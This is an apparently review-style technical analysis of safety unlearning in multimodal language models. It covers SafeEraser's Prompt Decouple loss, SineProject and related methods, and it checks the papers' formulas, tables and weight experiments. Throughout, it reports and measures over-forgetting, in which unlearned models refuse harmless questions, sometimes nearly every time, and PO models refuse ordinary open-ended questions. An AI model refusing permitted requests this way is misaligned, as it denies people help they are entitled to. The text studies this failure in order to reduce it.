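Chen and colleagues propose the Prompt Decouple (PD) loss to reduce over-forgetting. It trains the model on the normal answers in the prompt decouple set. It can be added to any of the four standard methods, and it lowered the Safe Answer Refusal Rate (SARR) from about 100 to about 30.

### How the loss works

Only the PD loss penalizes a model during training for refusing a forget-set question whatever the picture shows. Suppose PO training uses a question equally often with harmful and harmless pictures. A model that ignores the picture does best by giving the start of an apology and the start of a normal answer a probability of one half each, so its average loss on that choice is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that uses the picture can bring that loss close to zero.

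GD and KL don't train the model to give apologies, but they create a similar conflict. Instructions for making a gun and a canoe can begin with the same words, and training makes those words less likely after a picture of a gun and more likely after a picture of a canoe. The model cannot learn to do both from the text alone.

The paper's formula for the PD loss has a sign error. It gives the average log-likelihood of the normal answers, and minimising that would make them less likely. The formula needs a minus sign:

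$$\mathcal{L}_{PD} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{decouple}}\big[\log P_{\hat\theta}(A \mid I, Q)\big]$$

where 𝔼 is an average over the prompt decouple set, *D*<sub>PD</sub>. This is probably a misprint, since SARR would hardly have fallen if the training code had the same error. The combined loss has the right signs. With GD, it is

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\; -\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D_F,\hat\theta)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(D_R,\hat\theta)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(D_{PD},\hat\theta)$$

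The weights α, β and γ set how much the forget, retain and prompt decouple sets count. With KL, the β term is presumably the KL divergence, and with PO, ordinary training on refusals would replace the first term.

### A fall of about 70 points

The abstract of SafeEraser reports that the PD loss reduces SARR by 79.5% on the two LLaVA models, but the paper's own results don't support this figure. SARR fell by 66.3 to 72.7 points, with an average of 70.4. The percentage reductions are almost the same, because SARR started at 98.6 or 100 for every method. Chen and colleagues repeat the 79.5% figure in the conference abstract without deriving it.

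The table compares each method's published SARR with the average of its scores for the six categories of harm in the paper's appendix. The two should be the same.

| Method | 7B, published | 7B, category average | 13B, published | 13B, category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA + PD | 28.5 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| GD + PD | 28.0 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| KL + PD | 28.9 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| PO + PD | 30.3 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 |

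For GD on the 7B model, the paper seems to mix results from two training runs. The category average of 31.5 is the score Chen and colleagues report elsewhere for a run with different weights. The choice of run affects how GD ranks against the other methods, because it has the best published score on the 7B model but the worst category average.

For KL on the 13B model, the published SARR, attack success rate (ASR) on held-out questions and ROUGE-L score all match the 7B model's category averages, which looks like a copying error. The 13B model's own categories average a held-out ASR of 0.6%, not the published 3.8%. The overall result doesn't change, as SARR still falls by an average of 69.7 points when category averages are used throughout.

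The 7B model trained with GA and the PD loss scored only 2.0 on GPT-Eval and 7.7 on ScienceQA, so it had lost nearly all of its other abilities. Surprisingly, it still gave normal answers to 71.5% of the forget-set questions with harmless pictures, about as many as the PO model, which kept far more of its general ability. A model can therefore have a low SARR without working well in general. The GA model had probably just learned to answer the kind of pair it was trained on, which adds to the doubts about whether SARR tests new harmless objects.

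Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the PD loss does not fully solve over-forgetting. They also found that SARR stayed steady across training epochs once they added the loss, so longer training seems unlikely to fix the remaining failures.

### Large differences between categories

After PO with the PD loss, the 7B model failed on an average of about 30% of harmless pairs, but the rate varied widely by category. It was below 5% in the sex category and about 60% in the privacy category.

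| Category | SARR, PO + PD on the 7B model | Range over all four methods and both models |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 4.7 | 2.0–12.8 |
| Violence | 14.5 | 12.3–22.0 |
| Weapons | 29.5 | 21.2–31.2 |
| Hate speech | 32.2 | 28.0–38.7 |
| Illegal activity | 40.3 | 34.5–42.8 |
| Privacy | 60.3 | 57.3–65.0 |

Chen and colleagues do not explain these differences, but the wording of the questions may account for some of them. Privacy questions about covert filming, for example, stay harmful beside a harmless picture, so some of the refusals may be justified. By contrast, a sample question that seems to belong to the category on sex asks how to create an artwork on a similar theme, which is easy to answer when the picture is a painting of a lake.

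But wording can't be the whole explanation. The hate speech questions explicitly ask for hurtful remarks, yet their SARR is about half that of the privacy questions. The scoring may explain this, since GPT-4o receives only the response and could classify a bland description of the picture, or even the insults, as a normal answer.

The training answers may also be part of the problem. The vanilla model wrote them, and it may have refused some of the privacy questions even with a harmless picture. If human screeners missed any of those refusals, the PD loss would have taught the model to refuse. A flaw in the data would explain why the privacy score is so similar for methods as different as GA and PO. The paper does not separate refusals from gibberish, but reading the failed responses from the GD and KL models would help test this explanation. Neither method trains on apologies, so if many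 of the failures were polite refusals, the vanilla model's answers would be a likely source.

### Harmful answers and general ability

A loss that rewards normal answers to forget-set questions could also bring back harmful answers, but in most cases it did so only slightly. With PO, the ASR on training questions rose from 0.1% to 0.2% on the 7B model and from 0.1% to 2.2% on the 13B model. The increase on the 13B model appeared in all six categories, so it is probably real, but it is small compared with the 72.7-point fall in SARR.

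Hate speech was the exception. On training questions in this category, KL alone cut the 7B model's ASR from 44.5% to 16.2%, but KL with the PD loss cut it only to 32.6%, removing about a quarter of the harmful answers. On held-out questions, adding the PD loss raised the ASR from 7.3% to 21.1%. Much of this increase doesn't show in the overall ASR, which averages hate speech with the other five categories.

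The pictures may be part of the reason. A canoe looks nothing like a gun, but a harmless photograph of people can look much like one that the dataset pairs with requests for insults. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds of picture, training it to respond normally to one will affect its responses to the other. But the evidence is mixed. GD's ASR for hate speech barely changed on the 7B model, from 16.3% to 16.6%, and KL's fell from 6.8% to 1.1% on the 13B model. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so the jump on the 7B model could partly be chance.

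When Chen and colleagues repeated their tests with disguised harmful requests, the PD loss lowered the highest ASR from 4.9% to 2.9%.

Adding the PD loss greatly improved general ability with the methods that had damaged it most. With GD, it raised the 7B model's score on GQA, the test of reasoning about scenes, from 8.2 to 57.7, close to the vanilla model's 61.3. The model's ScienceQA score rose from 0.0 to 31.4, still less than half of the vanilla model's 67.8. The 13B model recovered more fully on ScienceQA, from 0.0 to 56.8 with GD and from 30.0 to 67.0 with KL. Scores on the retain set did not improve in the same way, and with GD they fell by one to three points.

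PO had done little damage on most benchmarks, so the PD loss had little to recover. But on MM-Vet, which uses open-ended questions, the PD loss raised the 7B model's score from 21.0 to 26.0 and the 13B model's from 18.5 to 23.4. This fits the suspicion that PO had made the models refuse some ordinary open-ended questions.

It is less clear that these gains come from separating questions from pictures. The PD loss also adds thousands of harmless examples to training, and any varied set of harmless examples might have protected the model's general ability. SafeEraser does not include a comparison that replaces the prompt decouple set with the same number of additional harmless pairs that do not reuse forget-set questions. The extra harmless data would probably not help with SARR, since the retain set alone did nothing to prevent over-forgetting, but it might account for much of the improvement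 on GQA and ScienceQA.

### Choosing the weights

Chen and colleagues tried three sets of weights on the 7B model. The general ability score here is ScienceQA.

| Method | α | β and γ | ASR, held-out questions | GPT-Eval | ScienceQA | SARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD + PD | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 82.8 | 48.7 | 28.0 |
| GD + PD | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82.4 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| GD + PD | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
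| KL + PD | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.8 | 78.3 | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| KL + PD | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 28.7 |
| KL + PD | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

With α at 1.5, the PD loss no longer protected the model. SARR returned to 100, and ScienceQA fell to zero. The forget term has no upper limit, so with a weight this large, gains on it can outweigh damage to the model's other answers. Suppose the loss on the forget set rises from 5 to 10 while the losses on the other two sets each rise from 1 to 10. With α at 1.5 and the other weights at 0.25, the forget set improves the total by 7.5 and the other two sets worsen it by 4.5, so the total improves by 3. With α at 0.5 and the other weights at 0.75, the forget set improves the total by only 2.5 and the other two worsen it by 13.5, so the total worsens by 11.

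A larger forget weight α reduced general ability, as Chen and colleagues write, but it did not improve forgetting for GD as they claim. GD's held-out ASR rose from 0.5% to 1.8% as α increased. KL's also rose, from 2.8% to 3.8%, and reached zero only when the model could no longer answer anything. The smallest forget weight tested gave GD its best result on every score in the table. A smaller one might do better, but the paper does not try any.

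The experiment can't show which weight matters most, because the three always add up to 2, so β and γ went down whenever α went up. The collapse could come from giving the forget set too much weight or from protecting everything else too little, and it probably depends on the ratio between the two.

It seems unlikely that GD with the PD loss scored higher on general benchmarks only because it pushed less hard on the forget set. The ScienceQA score of 31.4 in the main results matches the run in which α was 1.0 and the other two weights added up to 1.0. That run balanced harmful and harmless examples in the same way as the standard GD formula, which gives each side a weight of 1.

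### Changing the link between image and language

Garg and colleagues tried to reduce SARR further by changing how unlearning trains the projection layer. They argue that unlearning makes this layer unstable, so that small changes to some weights affect its output far more than equally small changes to others. They measure this imbalance with the condition number, the ratio of the largest effect to the smallest. During SafeEraser's unlearning, the condition number rose above one million in the second part of the layer.

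Their method, SineProject, freezes the layer's original weights *W* and adds the sine of a new set of trainable numbers, Δ*W*:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \sin(\Delta W)$$

The sine function applies to each number separately and always lies between −1 and 1, so no weight can drift far from its original value. If training pushes one of the new numbers to 10, the weight changes by only about −0.54. The condition number stayed below 1,000. The researchers froze the image encoder and trained LoRA matrices and the projection layer.

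The gain on SafeEraser was modest. Adding SineProject to PO and the PD loss lowered SARR from 30.3 to 25.8 on the 7B model and from 27.3 to 25.1 on the 13B model. Garg and colleagues describe these as reductions of 15% and 8%, which are relative figures; the absolute falls were 4.5 and 2.2 points. Forgetting was as good or slightly better, with held-out ASR on the 13B model falling from 2.4% to 0.8%.

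In the supplement, Garg and colleagues report that using SineProject with PO but without the PD loss left SARR on the 7B model at 100.0. Adding the PD loss brought it down to 25.8. They call stabilising the projection layer "both necessary and sufficient" for unlearning that preserves the link between images and language, but in their own test it did not reduce over-forgetting unless the model also trained on harmless counterexamples. This makes sense if over-forgetting comes mainly from the training data, which a more stable projection layer does not change.

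Even the small gain is uncertain. Garg and colleagues took their comparison scores from the SafeEraser paper, so differences in setup could account for some of it. They describe the PD loss as treating text-only examples separately from examples with images, although SafeEraser has no text-only pairs. They also report refusal rates above 99% across GD, KL and PO, whereas SafeEraser's GD and KL models almost never refused.

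### Harmless uses of the same objects

*Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs* (Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of harmless counterexamples to the contents of a picture. Two harmless subjects, such as a child and a bottle of wine, can become unsafe in combination, as when the child is drinking the wine. The method represents the unsafe combination as two objects joined by a relation, and trains the model to weaken that combination while preserving each object, the same relation between other objects, and other relations between the same two objects.

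SafeEraser's pairs replace the harmful object with a different one, so a model could pass by learning to refuse questions about guns and answer questions about canoes. The pairs don't test whether it can distinguish a harmful use of a knife from a harmless one, which is the harder and more useful distinction for many real requests.

So far the evidence for the relational method is limited. Anilkumar and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches a picture but does not write answers. They removed one harmless combination, a child eating a hamburger. For reworded captions, the similarity between caption and picture fell from 0.30 to −0.39, while scores for the examples they wanted to keep moved by at most 0.06. No one has yet tested whether a model that writes answers could make the same distinction.

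*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) instead uses separate parts of the loss to train a model to suppress the target answer and to refuse selectively. It reports good forgetting and refusal on the privacy benchmark MLLMU-Bench, where the model should refuse or answer depending on whom the question is about. SafeEraser would be a harder test of selective refusal, because the same question can call for either a refusal or an answer.
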